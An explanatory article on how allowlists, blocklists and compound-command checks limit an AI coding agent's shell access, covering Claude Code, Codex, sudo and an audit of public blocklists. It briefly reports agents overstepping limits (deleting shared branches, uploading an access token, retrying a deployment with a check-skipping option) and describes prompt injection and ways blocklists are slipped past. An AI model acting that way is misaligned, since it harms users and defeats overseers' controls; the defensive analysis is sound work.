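# Allowlists, blocklists and the rejection of compound commands as limits on an AI agent's shell access

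## What does a command list check when an agent uses a shell?

A command list specifies which commands an AI agent may run on a computer. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then outputs the next call. Many agents can use a shell, such as bash on Linux, which is a program that interprets a line of text and starts the programs named in it. An agent with a shell can run any program that its user account can run. It can search files and run tests, but it can also delete a folder or send a private file to an outside server.

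An allowlist (older texts say whitelist) contains the commands that may run without further approval. A blocklist, which many products call a denylist or deny rules, lists the commands that the system refuses. Many systems use both, and some also refuse any line that joins several commands, whatever those commands are.

A developer might ask an agent to repair a failing test in a code repository, a folder of source files with a record of their earlier versions. The agent has to read several files, edit one, run the tests and make a commit, which adds the change to the record on the developer's own machine. It must not push, because a push copies commits to the server that the rest of the team works from, and it must not delete anyone else's work. Even this ordinary job is awkward for a command list, because `git commit` and `git push` start the same program, git, and differ in one word. A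 rule about whole programs cannot permit the first and forbid the second, so the rule has to cover the words after the program's name.

### From the model's text to the shell

The model only requests shell commands. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, receives these requests, checks them and runs the commands. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who want to give the company's Claude models a shell, describes how this works. The model produces a tool call, a structured message containing one string such as `pytest tests/test_invoice.py` (pytest runs tests for Python code). The harness passes the string to a bash process, collects the command's output, including error messages, and sends that text back to the model. The model then requests another command or answers in words.

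A command list should be applied after the harness receives the command string and before bash does. The developer has to add this check, because Anthropic leaves the shell process, the time limit and the safety checks to the developer's application, and the basic loop in the guide passes each string straight to bash. A call to this tool has only two input fields, one for the command and one for restarting the shell, so the harness gets no separate list of the programs that will start and no statement of what the command is for.

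A command's effect can also depend on earlier commands. The harness in Anthropic's guide keeps one bash process running between calls, so a change of folder, a setting or a new file carries over to the next command. For example, `cat notes.txt` may print a different file after the agent has moved to another folder. A check that looks at one command string at a time misses this unless the harness tracks the shell's state.

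### A line of text and an argument list

Bash processes the string in several steps before it starts a program. GNU, the project that maintains bash, lists them in the *Shell Operation* page of its manual. Bash first breaks the text into words and operators, following the rules for quotation marks, and groups them into commands. It then performs expansions, which replace some words with others (`*.py` becomes the names of all matching files), and sets up redirections, which change where a command reads its input or writes its output.

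The operating system ultimately receives a command as separate parts, not as one line. On Linux, the call that executes a program is execve. Ubuntu's manual page, *execve*, lists three inputs: the program's location, an array of strings for its arguments, and a second array for its environment settings. The first array is called the argument list. By convention, it starts with the program's own file name, followed by the arguments.

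The commit in the repair job shows the difference. Suppose the model proposes this line:

`git commit -m "Fix rounding; add a test"`

When an agent runs `git commit -m "Fix rounding; add a test"`, bash removes the quotation marks and passes git four strings: `git`, `commit`, `-m` and `Fix rounding; add a test`. The semicolon is an ordinary character inside the last string. Without the quotation marks, it would end the git command, and bash would look for a program named `add`. To distinguish these two cases, a check has to parse quotation marks as bash does, not just search the line for semicolons.

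The argument list is easier to check than the command text because bash has already interpreted the text, but the list omits redirections. When bash sets up a redirection, it removes the operator and the file name from the list, so in `ls > files.txt` the program `ls` receives only its own name. Someone who saw only that list would not know that bash had just created or emptied a file. The list also doesn't exist until bash has processed the command, and the harness makes its decision before then. The command text is available at that point and contains everything bash will act on, though it takes some skill to read.

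A harness can avoid part of this difficulty by starting programs without a shell. Python's subprocess module passes every character, including shell operators, to the new program unchanged unless the programmer explicitly asks for a shell, according to its documentation, which aldwinaldwin (2019) quoted on the language's bug tracker. A semicolon then cannot start a second command. However, the agent can no longer combine programs in one line, which is normal practice. Anthropic's examples of everyday use include one line that runs the tests and then a coverage report, and another that stages and commits a change.

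### What the operators do

A shell operator is a symbol that joins commands or redirects their input or output. The table lists the common operators. It also includes command substitution, which is strictly a form of nesting but matters to a check for the same reason.

| Symbol | What bash does | Harmless example | Effect of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Runs one command, waits for it to finish, then runs the next | `pwd; ls` | Prints the current folder's name, then its contents |
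| `&&` | Runs the second command only if the first succeeds | `cd docs && ls` | Lists `docs` if the move into it worked |
| `\|\|` | Runs the second command only if the first fails | `ls docs \|\| echo "none"` | Prints "none" if the listing failed |
| `\|` | Feeds the output of one command into the next | `ls \| wc -l` | Counts the lines in the listing |
| `&` | Starts a command without waiting for it | `sleep 5 &` | Waits five seconds in the background |
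| `>` | Sends output to a file, creating it or emptying it first | `date > today.txt` | Puts the date in a file |
| `>>` | Adds output to the end of a file | `date >> log.txt` | Adds the date to a log |
| `<` | Takes input from a file | `wc -l < log.txt` | Counts the lines in the log |
| `$(...)` | Runs the inner command and puts its output in its place | `echo "Today is $(date)"` | Prints a sentence with the date in it |

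Every command returns a number called its exit status, and zero means success. GNU's *Lists of Commands* specifies that bash runs what follows `&&` only if the command before it returns zero. The agent in the repair job might well propose `pytest && git commit -m "Fix rounding"`, which commits the change only if the tests pass. A careful programmer would write the same line, so operators like `&&` are not in themselves a sign of trouble, but they mean a check must cover more than one command.

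What a line does beyond its first command depends on the operator. GNU's *Pipelines* specifies that each command in a pipeline normally runs in its own process, so a rule that matches `ls` covers only half of `ls | wc -l`. Redirection affects a file without adding a program, and GNU warns that `>` cuts an existing file to zero length. Command substitution puts the extra command inside an argument of another. The last example begins with `echo` but also runs `date`, and the double quotation marks do not prevent this, although they would have made a semicolon harmless.

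For the purposes of a command list, a compound command is any line in which operators or nesting make the shell run more than one command. The GNU bash manual uses the term more narrowly, for constructs of the shell's programming language such as loops, conditionals and groups. By the broader definition, `pwd; ls` is a compound command and `date > today.txt` is not, though there may be good reason to check both closely.

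### Refuse, ask or allow

Once the harness has the text of a command, it can block the command, ask a person to approve it, or run it without approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, has deny, ask and allow rules for these three outcomes and checks them in that order, according to its permission documentation. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the same three-way choice as common practice among agents that work in a terminal.

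An example configuration in Anthropic's documentation nearly fits the repair job. It allows commits without asking for approval and refuses commands that begin with `git push`. Reading files needs no rule, because Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `cat` and `grep`, without asking. Editing can go through a separate tool that has its own rules and doesn't use the shell.

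Suppose nobody has written a rule for `pytest`, the command that runs the tests. When no rule matches a command, the default decision determines whether to run it, refuse it, or ask. This default can matter more than the rules. A blocklist that runs unmatched commands lets through everything its author failed to think of, while an allowlist that refuses them stops the agent at the first useful command its author forgot.

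In its manual mode, Claude Code shows the developer an approval prompt, which asks them to accept or refuse one proposed command and includes a short description such as "Run the test suite" alongside the command. The developer can also accept the command and choose not to be asked again about commands of that kind. For shell commands, this choice saves a new allow rule for later sessions in the same repository. An allowlist can therefore grow from answers given during other work, without anyone deliberately writing a policy.

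Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts. The company links this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That may be right, but the percentage doesn't prove it, since a careful reviewer would also accept nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic has moved away from asking people first. Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that from 14 August, new sessions on most plans would start in a mode where a model judge (a language model that decides in place of a person) reviews proposed actions.

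The developer could also have written "do not push" in the agent's instructions, which would make a push less likely. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code permits. A deny rule therefore makes the harness refuse a matching command even if the model has misread the instruction, lost track of it in a long session or found a seemingly good reason to ignore it.

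The instruction does have one advantage: "Do not push" covers every way of pushing, because it states an outcome. The deny rule covers only text that matches its pattern, and Anthropic cautions that a rule against `git push` will not match a push in another form. It makes sense to use both, as long as nobody relies on the instruction in the prompt to block a push.

A command list controls only whether a program may start, even when its rules match the command text perfectly. For example, `pytest` executes the code in the repository's tests, including any code the agent has just written, and the list does not check what that code does. Limits on a running program must come from another mechanism, mainly a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network a process can reach.

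### Where unwanted commands come from

In its engineering post, Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model with its own goal. For a command list, overeagerness and misalignment are much alike, because in both the model pursues something its user did not ask for. That leaves three sources of dangerous actions, and a list's chance of stopping the action is different for each.

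An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what a command will affect. Anthropic's examples are an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch (a separate line of work in a repository) for its own. In the repair job, the agent might delete a colleague's branch because it looks like leftover clutter. Lists work best against this kind of error, because a mistaken agent has no reason to phrase the command unusually. A rule against the ordinary form therefore has a fair chance of matching, and an ask rule gives the developer a moment to recognise the branch. But the list doesn't record who owns each branch, so if deleting branches is on the allowlist, the agent can delete a colleague's branch as well as its own.

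Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. For example, a comment in a source file might tell the agent to send the repository's passwords to some address. The comment can mislead the model, but it does not affect how the harness applies its rules, because the harness matches commands against patterns and takes no instructions from the files. The attacker can still influence which command the model proposes. A blocklist lets through any command its author did not list. A short allowlist that refuses everything else limits the attacker to what the permitted commands can do, which is much less.

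The third source is a model that goes beyond its task. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, but its internal log included cases of overeagerness. One agent deleted branches on a shared server after misinterpreting an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A list can block such a command however helpful the model's reasons sound. The model then receives the refusal as a result and uses it to choose its next command. In another of Anthropic's cases, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. A list has to catch each new attempt separately, but the harness can also count the refused attempts. In Claude Code's auto mode, three refusals in a row or twenty in a session stop the model and bring in a person.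 Those refusals come from a model judge, but a harness could count a plain list's refusals in the same way.

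## How does an allowlist decide which commands may run?

An allow rule describes a set of commands that the harness can run without asking for approval. The set may contain one exact line of text, every line that fits a pattern, or every command whose argument list begins with specified arguments. Claude Code's shell rules use exact text and patterns, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compares argument lists. A larger set reduces approval prompts but lets more commands run without anyone checking them first.

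### Exact text

A Claude Code rule for shell commands has the form `Bash(...)`, with the command inside the parentheses. A rule without an asterisk matches only that exact command. For example, `Bash(npm run build)` permits `npm run build`, which runs a JavaScript project's build script, but not the same command with an extra option after `build`.

In the repair job, `Bash(pytest tests/test_invoice.py)` would let the agent run one test file any number of times. If the agent adds `-v` for more detailed output, the developer sees a prompt. Exact rules therefore suit commands that hardly ever change, such as a project's build. They are also easy to review, because each rule contains the whole command that will run.

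### Text with wildcards

An asterisk in a Claude Code rule matches any text, including spaces, so it can stand for several arguments. Anthropic advises developers to write out the command and use asterisks only for the parts that vary, because the words before the first asterisk limit what the rule permits. For example, `Bash(git log *)` permits git's history command with any options, while `Bash(git *)` permits every git command, including `git push`.

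A space before the asterisk changes which commands a rule matches. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` but not `lsof`, a different program that lists open files, while `Bash(ls*)` matches both. In the repair job, `Bash(git commit*)` would also permit `git commit-graph`, a maintenance command unrelated to saving a change. Adding the space excludes it. `Bash(ls *)` still permits a plain `ls`, but only because the rule has no other asterisk. `Bash(* --help *)` has two, so it matches `npm --help x` but not `npm --help`.

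A wildcard placed too early in a rule is more dangerous. Many programs take a subcommand, a word such as `commit` that determines what the program does. Someone who writes `Bash(git * main)` to allow commands that inspect the main branch, such as `git log --oneline main`, also allows `git merge main` and `git push origin main`, because the asterisk matches any subcommand. It also matches any options before the subcommand, and one of git's options starts another program.

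Claude Code now warns at startup about an allow rule of this kind. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an earlier version of the same documentation, included `Bash(git * main)` in its sample allowlist, next to a deny rule for `git push *`. The deny rule would have stopped an ordinary push to main, but not a merge. A developer in a hurry can easily write such a rule, since the vendor's own example contained one.

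### A prefix of the argument list

Codex uses a rule called `prefix_rule`, which compares the start of a command's argument list with a pattern. OpenAI's *Rules* gives an example for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. The pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` covers commands that display a pull request, a proposed change to a repository. It matches `gh pr view 7888` and `gh pr view --repo openai/codex`. It does not match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because `--repo` is where the pattern requires `view`.

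Comparing whole arguments avoids the trouble with spaces. `ls` and `lsof` are different strings, and extra spaces between two words don't change the argument list. The rule also has no wildcard that could match a subcommand. However, Codex has to work out the argument list from the command text, which it attempts only for fairly simple lines.

A position in the pattern can hold several alternatives. OpenAI (2026) published two rules from its own configuration, one permitting `gh pr` with either `view` or `list`, the other permitting `kubectl` with `get`, `describe` or `logs`. Kubectl controls Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers. OpenAI says it allows these commands because they only inspect things. But inspection can still expose secrets, because Kubernetes also stores passwords and keys as resources, and `get` can print them if the engineer's account has permission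 to read them.

An `allow` decision in Codex exempts the command from the sandbox as well as the prompt, so an overly broad rule removes both protections. The decision is optional and defaults to `allow`, so a rule meant to forbid a command will permit it if the author writes only the pattern.

### Tests inside a rule

A Codex rule can carry its own tests. The author lists commands the rule should cover under `match` and commands it should not cover under `not_match`, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules. A rule for commits in the repair job might look like this:

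```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "commit"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ['git commit -m "Fix rounding"'],
    not_match = ["git commit-graph write", "git push"],
)
```

If a colleague later shortens the pattern to `["git"]`, both `not_match` examples fail, and the mistake is caught before the rule takes effect. A separate command, `codex execpolicy check`, takes a rules file and a proposed command and prints the strictest decision along with every rule that matched. This helps when a file has dozens of rules and nobody remembers how they combine.

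These tests check only the examples their author wrote down, so they would not reveal a dangerous `git commit` option that the author had never heard of. They are still worth writing, because most of the errors described above are easy to find by trying one near miss.

### When several rules match

A command can match both an allow rule and a deny rule. Claude Code checks deny rules first and allow rules last, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. In an example from Anthropic, one rule denies `aws *`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud services, and another allows `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files. Claude Code refuses `aws s3 ls` because it matches the deny rule first.

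OpenAI's Codex reaches the same result with different names. It ranks `forbidden` above `prompt` and `prompt` above `allow`, and the most restrictive match applies. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* describes the same precedence for Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent. A deny rule in Copilot CLI holds even when the user has turned on the option that allows everything.

Narrow deny rules can therefore make exceptions to a broad allow rule, but a broad deny rule can't have exceptions. A developer who wants the agent to list stored files on Amazon's cloud and do nothing else there has to allow that one command, leave out the broad deny rule, and let the default decision apply to the rest.

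This restriction makes rules from different people easier to combine. Claude Code reads rules from an organisation's administrators, the project's repository and the developer's own settings, and a denial at any of these levels overrides permission at the others. An administrator who denies `git push` doesn't have to read everybody's allow rules, and a developer can't accidentally cancel the denial by clicking "don't ask again". However, according to Anthropic, a mod (an add-on that the user installs) can approve a command that a deny rule blocks if the machine has neither managed settings nor a company login in use.

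Since a narrow deny rule works as an exception, a policy can allow a whole program and deny its worst subcommand. GitHub gives an example that allows all git commands except `git push`. This would be a poor policy for the repair job, because it would stop the agent from pushing in the ordinary way but let it delete a colleague's local branch without asking.

### Read-only commands and wrappers

Some products allow certain read-only commands by default, so developers don't have to list every harmless command themselves. Claude Code's read-only set includes `cat`, `grep`, `ls`, `wc`, `diff` and read-only forms of git. Developers can't edit the set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it. Copilot CLI also runs read-only shell commands automatically.

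Whether a command is read-only can depend on its options. `sort` normally prints lines in order, but one of its options writes to a file. When an agent uses an unquoted wildcard with such a program, the shell replaces the wildcard with file names, and a file name that looks like an option can change what the program does. The harness can't detect this from the original command text, so Claude Code prompts for approval first. It doesn't prompt for `ls *.ts`, because every option of `ls` only reads.

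Some commands can disclose secrets without changing any files. For example, `ps` lists running programs, and with certain options it also prints their environment settings, which often include passwords. Claude Code asks before running `ps` with those options. According to Anthropic, part of that check works only from version 2.1.290 onwards, so the company is evidently still correcting a set that users can't correct.

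Wrappers cause the opposite problem, because they can keep a permitted command from matching its rule. `timeout 30 npm test` runs the tests with a thirty-second limit, but the line begins with `timeout`. Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers, including `timeout`, `time`, `nice` and `nohup`, before it compares the command with the rules. `Bash(npm test *)` therefore still matches, and so would a deny rule for the inner command.

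A command may also start by setting an environment variable, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. Claude Code's allow rules match such a command only if the variable is on a list of known safe ones, since some variables change which code a program loads. Its deny and ask rules match regardless of which variable is set.

Claude Code doesn't remove some wrappers, such as `watch`, which repeats another command every few seconds. A rule such as `Bash(watch *)` would permit any command placed after `watch`, so Claude Code won't approve `watch` based on a prefix rule. The developer has to approve the command at the prompt or write an exact rule for the whole line.

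### An allowlist for the repair job

Since reading and editing files need no shell rules, a short configuration for Claude Code only has to let the agent run the tests, stage its change (mark it for the next commit) and commit it:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(pytest *)",
      "Bash(git add *)",
      "Bash(git commit *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(git push *)"
    ]
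  }
}
```

The table applies these rules to six harmless commands in Claude Code's manual mode, which asks about commands that no rule covers.

| Proposed command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest` | Runs | A final asterisk after a space also matches the bare command |
| `timeout 60 pytest tests/test_invoice.py` | Runs | Claude Code removes `timeout` before matching |
| `git status` | Runs | It belongs to the built-in read-only set |
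| `git commit -m "Fix rounding"` | Runs | It matches the rule for commits |
| `python -m pytest` | Asks | It runs the same tests, but the text begins with `python` |
| `git push --dry-run` | Refused | It only reports what a push would do, but it matches the deny rule |

Four of the results are what the developer wants, and the other two err on the side of caution. Refusing the dry run does little harm. But the agent may well propose `python -m pytest` repeatedly, and the developer will soon want a rule that allows it. `Bash(python -m pytest *)` is enough. The shorter `Bash(python *)` would also end the prompts, but it would let the agent run any Python program it can write.

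### Allowed programs that run other code

The narrower rule still permits a lot, because pytest runs any code the agent has written into the tests. An agent that may edit files and run tests can therefore run new code with access to everything the user account can reach.

Build tools raise the same problem. `npm run build` looks up `build` in a project file and runs whatever command it finds there, so even an exact rule restricts only the script's name. A git repository may also contain hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically at certain moments. Claude Code asks for approval before running a line that changes to a different folder and then uses git, because git might run that folder's hooks.

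Denying access to particular files doesn't close this gap. Claude Code applies rules against reading or editing a file to its own file tools and to shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`. Anthropic notes that these rules don't cover a Python or Node script that opens the file itself. A test can open files this way, so only limits on the running process will stop it.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judge reviews actions, sometimes considers earlier edits. Willison quotes default rules that let the agent install a project's listed packages or run certain builds if it hasn't changed the manifest (the file that lists the packages) in that session. The permission doesn't cover packages the agent picks itself. A harness without a model judge could apply the same condition by recording which files the agent edits. The condition would be little use for the tests in the repair job,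 though, because the agent has to change the code and then run it.

Environment runners such as `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run` start a command inside a prepared environment. Claude Code strips `timeout` before checking a command against its rules, but it doesn't strip these runners. A rule such as `Bash(devbox run *)` therefore permits whatever follows `run`, including a command that deletes the project. Anthropic recommends writing a separate rule for each inner command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

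The program `find` locates files by name, age or size, but some of its options delete the files it finds, write to other files or start another program. Claude Code won't approve commands with these options under the rule `Bash(find *)`. A developer who regularly clears a build folder can write an exact rule such as `Bash(find build -type f -delete)`. An exact rule doesn't work if the command contains an asterisk, because Claude Code reads the asterisk as a wildcard. The developer must then approve the command each time or write a hook for the harness, a small script that examines a proposed command and can approve it.

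The earlier Anthropic documentation listed two such options of `find`. The current version adds others, including one that writes files and one that reads its search paths from a file. Whoever maintains an allowlist needs to know the options of every program on it, and an old program like `find` has many.

### Rules about arguments

A rule can also permit a program only with certain arguments, but Anthropic calls such patterns fragile and gives the example `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`. Curl transfers data to and from web addresses, and the rule is meant to limit it to GitHub. The rule doesn't match when an option comes before the address, when the address starts with `https` instead of `http`, or when the shell takes the address from a variable. It also doesn't match a request to another site that redirects to GitHub.

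The documentation doesn't mention a further flaw in the example, which is the space before the asterisk. If that space counts here as it does in `ls *`, the rule permits GitHub's front page but none of the pages below it. The rule also doesn't limit the agent to GitHub, because the asterisk covers everything after the space and curl accepts several addresses in one command.

Codex has a related limitation. Its rules compare arguments by position, as the `gh` example showed, so they work well for a subcommand that always comes first but badly for an address that may follow any number of options.

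To restrict web access, Anthropic suggests denying curl and similar programs in the shell and giving the agent a separate fetching tool, whose rules apply to the requested site's host name. Another option is a hook that checks the addresses in a command. Neither controls a program that opens its own network connection, so enforcing the restriction reliably also requires network limits in the sandbox.

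### Fail-safe defaults

Most of the near misses so far led to a prompt, which is the main advantage of an allowlist. The principle behind it, called fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless a rule permits it. E. Glaser suggested this in 1965, and by 1975 it was one of eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers.

One argument for this is that nobody considers everything in a large system with equal care, and whatever the designers overlooked is safer closed than open. Another is that people notice mistakes sooner. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to block something that should be allowed, which a user with work to do notices quickly, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes something tends to let it through, and ordinary use may never reveal the error. The developer in the repair job, for example, learns that `python -m pytest` is missing from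 the allowlist the first time the agent tries it.

This reasoning applies to rules that are missing or too narrow. A rule that is too broad allows commands it shouldn't, just as a faulty exclusion does, and no prompt reveals the mistake. Prompts also encourage people to write broad rules, because they interrupt the work and a shorter pattern prevents them.

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which in practice permit nearly as much. Those two percentages may refer to all users or only to those with a rule. Even if they refer only to those with a rule, almost half of the people who wrote rules had in practice allowed all or nearly all commands.

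In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules that are too broad, so that the model judge checks the commands they would have let through. These include rules that allow the whole shell, interpreters with a wildcard, or package managers' run commands. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay in force. This requires a list of the rules that are too broad, which is a blocklist applied to an allowlist, and Anthropic acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

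## Why is a blocklist hard to keep complete?

The blocklist in the repair job has one rule, against `git push`. Suppose the developer also wants to stop the agent from destroying uncommitted work. That is harder to write as a rule because it describes an outcome, not a command. A program can delete a file, overwrite it, move another file on top of it or empty it, and Linux comes with many programs that can do at least one of these. A blocklist protects the work only if it covers all of them.

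An allowlist needs only the commands that the job requires, so a destructive program its author has never heard of stays off the list. If a blocklist omits the same program, the other rules and the default decision determine whether it runs, which is the reason for fail-safe defaults.

A blocklist can leave out a program entirely. It can also name a program but miss some of the ways to start it, as the rule against `git push` does. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't treat a deny rule in Claude Code as a security boundary around the program.

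A Claude Code deny rule that names the whole shell tool, `Bash`, has neither gap. It removes the tool from the model's context, so the model can't call it. This works because the harness defines its own tools and has a full list of them, but not of everything the programs on a computer can do. The rule would also end the repair job, since the agent could no longer run the tests.

### The warning in the sudo manual

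Administrators had this problem long before AI agents. Sudo is a program that lets a user run commands with the rights of another account, usually root, which can do anything on the machine. In its configuration file, the word ALL permits every command and an exclamation mark before a command excludes it, so an administrator can write a blocklist by permitting everything and then excluding particular commands.

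Sudo's manual warns that allowing every command except those on a list is generally not effective. In its example, a user named bill may run everything except shells and `su`, a command for switching to another account. The rule doesn't really stop him, and the manual calls such restrictions "advisory at best". Sudo recognises a program by its location and name, so bill can get around the rule by giving a blocked program a new name or starting it from inside another program. Adding more names to the list wouldn't help, because he can always choose another name.

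An agent that can write files and run them can get past a blocklist even if it isn't trying to. Many projects, for example, contain a clean-up script that deletes old build files. A deny rule for `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't match the command that starts the script, so the agent may run the script in good faith and delete something the developer wanted to keep.

Another of the manual's examples shows why a technique that works for an allowlist can fail for a blocklist. An operator is allowed to run a backup script stored in a folder that the operator can change. The administrator therefore records a digest, a short code computed from the script's contents, and sudo refuses to run the script if its contents no longer match. A digest would be nearly useless in a deny rule, because a changed copy wouldn't match the rule and sudo would let it run.

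The warning against blocklists was in circulation by February 2002, when Long (2002), in *the !*, asked sudo's mailing list whether it was true after reading it in a separate security document. O'Reilly's *Restricting root's Abilities via sudo*, a recipe from the *Linux Security Cookbook*, advises administrators to list every permitted command and make sure that none of them can open a shell. It calls the reverse approach, listing the forbidden commands, "prohibitively difficult to do securely".

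Arch Linux's newer copy of the manual, *SUDOERS(5)*, keeps the warning word for word, although sudo has gained features since. One newer feature checks the programs that a permitted program starts, including shells opened from an editor. It doesn't check commands built into a shell, and it can't stop a shell from reading or writing sensitive files.

Excluding commands is easier when the starting set is small, but even people who know sudo well can leave gaps. Both copies of the sudoers manual have a sample rule for a single program that lets a user change anybody's password except root's. The older rule excludes one exact command. The newer one excludes any arguments that contain the word "root", but according to Arch Linux's copy, it still permits an option that the administrator may not want.

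### A catalogued weakness

The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of recurring flaws in software and hardware, lists this problem as *CWE-184*, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs" (titled "Incomplete Blacklist" until 2020). The entry covers any protection mechanism that relies on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. For a command blocklist, the input is the text of the proposed command.

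According to MITRE, developers check for inputs they know to be bad, such as special characters that can start a new command, as a quick fix instead of repairing the underlying fault. These lists often cover only the best-known cases. One example in MITRE's entry is an AI agent platform whose incomplete list failed to prevent unwanted operating-system commands.

Testing may not reveal the gaps in a blocklist. According to MITRE, common attempts to get past such a list might fail while small variations succeed. The list's author will have thought of the obvious destructive commands, so a developer who tries those will see the harness refuse them all and may conclude that the list works.

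MITRE advises developers not to rely on a list of bad inputs alone, and to add a mechanism that accepts only good ones, such as an allowlist. It recommends using the list of bad inputs only to detect suspicious activity. This is stricter than the usual practice with coding agents, where a deny rule blocks any command it matches.

### When a blocklist refuses too much

A blocklist with gaps can still refuse a lot of harmless work. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its bash tool included a sample check with three forbidden patterns: `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything from the top of the file system down; the word `format`; and a short piece of shell code that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer can't run anything else.

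The check searched the whole command as plain text for the three patterns and, if it found one, returned a refusal that named it. It didn't separate the program from its arguments or take account of quotation marks. It refuses every command in this table, though all of them are harmless in an ordinary project.

| Proposed command | Pattern found | What the command does |
|---|---|---|
| `git log --format=%s` | `format` | Prints the subject line of each commit |
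| `npm run format` | `format` | Runs the project's script for tidying code |
| `grep "information" README.md` | `format` | Searches a text file for a word that contains "format" |
| `rm -rf /tmp/invoice-test` | `rm -rf /` | Deletes one temporary folder |

`format` was presumably on the blocklist because the Windows command of that name prepares a disk and erases its contents. The usual Linux programs for that job have other names, so in a bash session on Linux the pattern blocks a harmless log command and doesn't prevent the accidental erasure it seems meant to stop.

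The pattern for the self-copying code has a different fault. Bash requires a space after the opening brace, but the pattern has none, so it matches a version that bash rejects as a syntax error and misses the version that works. Typing mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to notice in a deny rule. The remedy is to store an example command next to the rule and automatically test the rule against it, as Codex does with `match`.

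In the repair job, refusing the log command would do little direct harm. The agent would read the message, drop the option and get a longer listing. But an agent that keeps trying to run a harmful command also rewords it after a refusal, and counting refusals doesn't distinguish the two cases. Under the limit of three refusals in a row that Claude Code's auto mode uses, a few attempts to print the project history in the wrong format would stop the agent.

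The developer could narrow the rule to match `format` only as the program's name. That would remove the first three refusals in the table, but the rule would then miss the program whenever something else came before it on the line. A wider pattern catches more unwanted commands but also blocks more legitimate ones. Anthropic has since replaced the sample with an allowlist, explaining that a blocklist misses any command its developer didn't anticipate.

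### An audit of 1,709 blocklists

In a June 2026 preprint, Chen and Lin measured how complete blocklists are in practice. They collected 1,709 lists from public GitHub repositories, containing 13,332 rules in total, or about eight per list. (They once give the number of lists as 1,731 in the introduction, but every breakdown adds up to 1,709.) The lists were project settings for three agents: 1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for the open-source agent OpenCode and 136 for Codex.

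The audit covers seven things a command can do to a file: read it, write to it, create it, delete it, copy it, change its mode (who may read, write or run it) or change its owner. Chen and Lin checked the lists against one reference computer running Debian 13.5 with the standard set of tools. They counted a command only after running it in a sandbox and confirming its effect on a test file.

A list "incompletely blocks" an operation if it refuses at least one command that performs the operation but allows at least one other command on the same computer that also does. If the list refuses every such command, it fully blocks the operation. If it refuses none, the list is not counted for that operation, because its author may not have wanted to block it.

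Among the lists that addressed a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% blocked it incompletely, depending on the operation. Each percentage excludes the lists that didn't address that operation, so it isn't a share of all 1,709 lists.

Chen and Lin also counted how many commands each incomplete list would have to add. The table gives the smallest, mean and largest numbers.

| Operation | Smallest | Mean | Largest |
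|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change a file's owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Change a file's mode | 1 | 3 | 13 |

For most operations the mean is close to the largest number, so the typical list blocked a few well-known commands and allowed nearly all the others. One list in the paper was meant to keep the agent away from files that store passwords and settings. Its six rules each named a familiar program that prints or searches text. Going by the table, such a list would need about two hundred more rules.

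The often-repeated figure of 217 applies only to reading. A developer who wants to control who can change a file's mode may need just three more rules, which they could realistically add in an afternoon. To close the gaps for every operation a blocklist addressed, its author would have to add 180 commands on average and 603 at most.

Some of these counts may be too high. Another comparison in the paper covers 144 commands, fewer than the 217 for reading alone, and Chen and Lin don't explain the difference. The 217 may include some programs more than once. Even so, the overcount would have to be very large for a person to be able to fill the gap for reading by hand.

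### Why the lists have gaps

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for why blocklists are incomplete. They found support for two: people who write blocklists don't know the less common commands, and they leave versatile commands off the list because the agent needs them for other work. Chen and Lin rejected the third explanation, that people miss commands whose purpose seems unrelated to what the commands can do.

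The paper uses a Debian survey of installed software to test whether lists miss commands because the people writing them don't know those commands. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing, which fits that explanation. However, the paper contradicts itself about deletion. It says in one sentence that popularity has essentially no bearing on the gaps for deletion, then claims in the next that the effect holds for all seven operations.

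The evidence that developers leave versatile commands off blocklists on purpose is weaker than it looks. Commands with several uses got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands with one use, which is a small effect on the scale that Chen and Lin quote. The way gaps are counted could also produce this difference. A command that can read, write and copy is counted against lists that address any of those operations, so it has more chances to appear as a gap even if developers leave out commands at random. It is still plausible that they leave out versatile commands deliberately, since they can hardly deny git to an agent that has to make commits.

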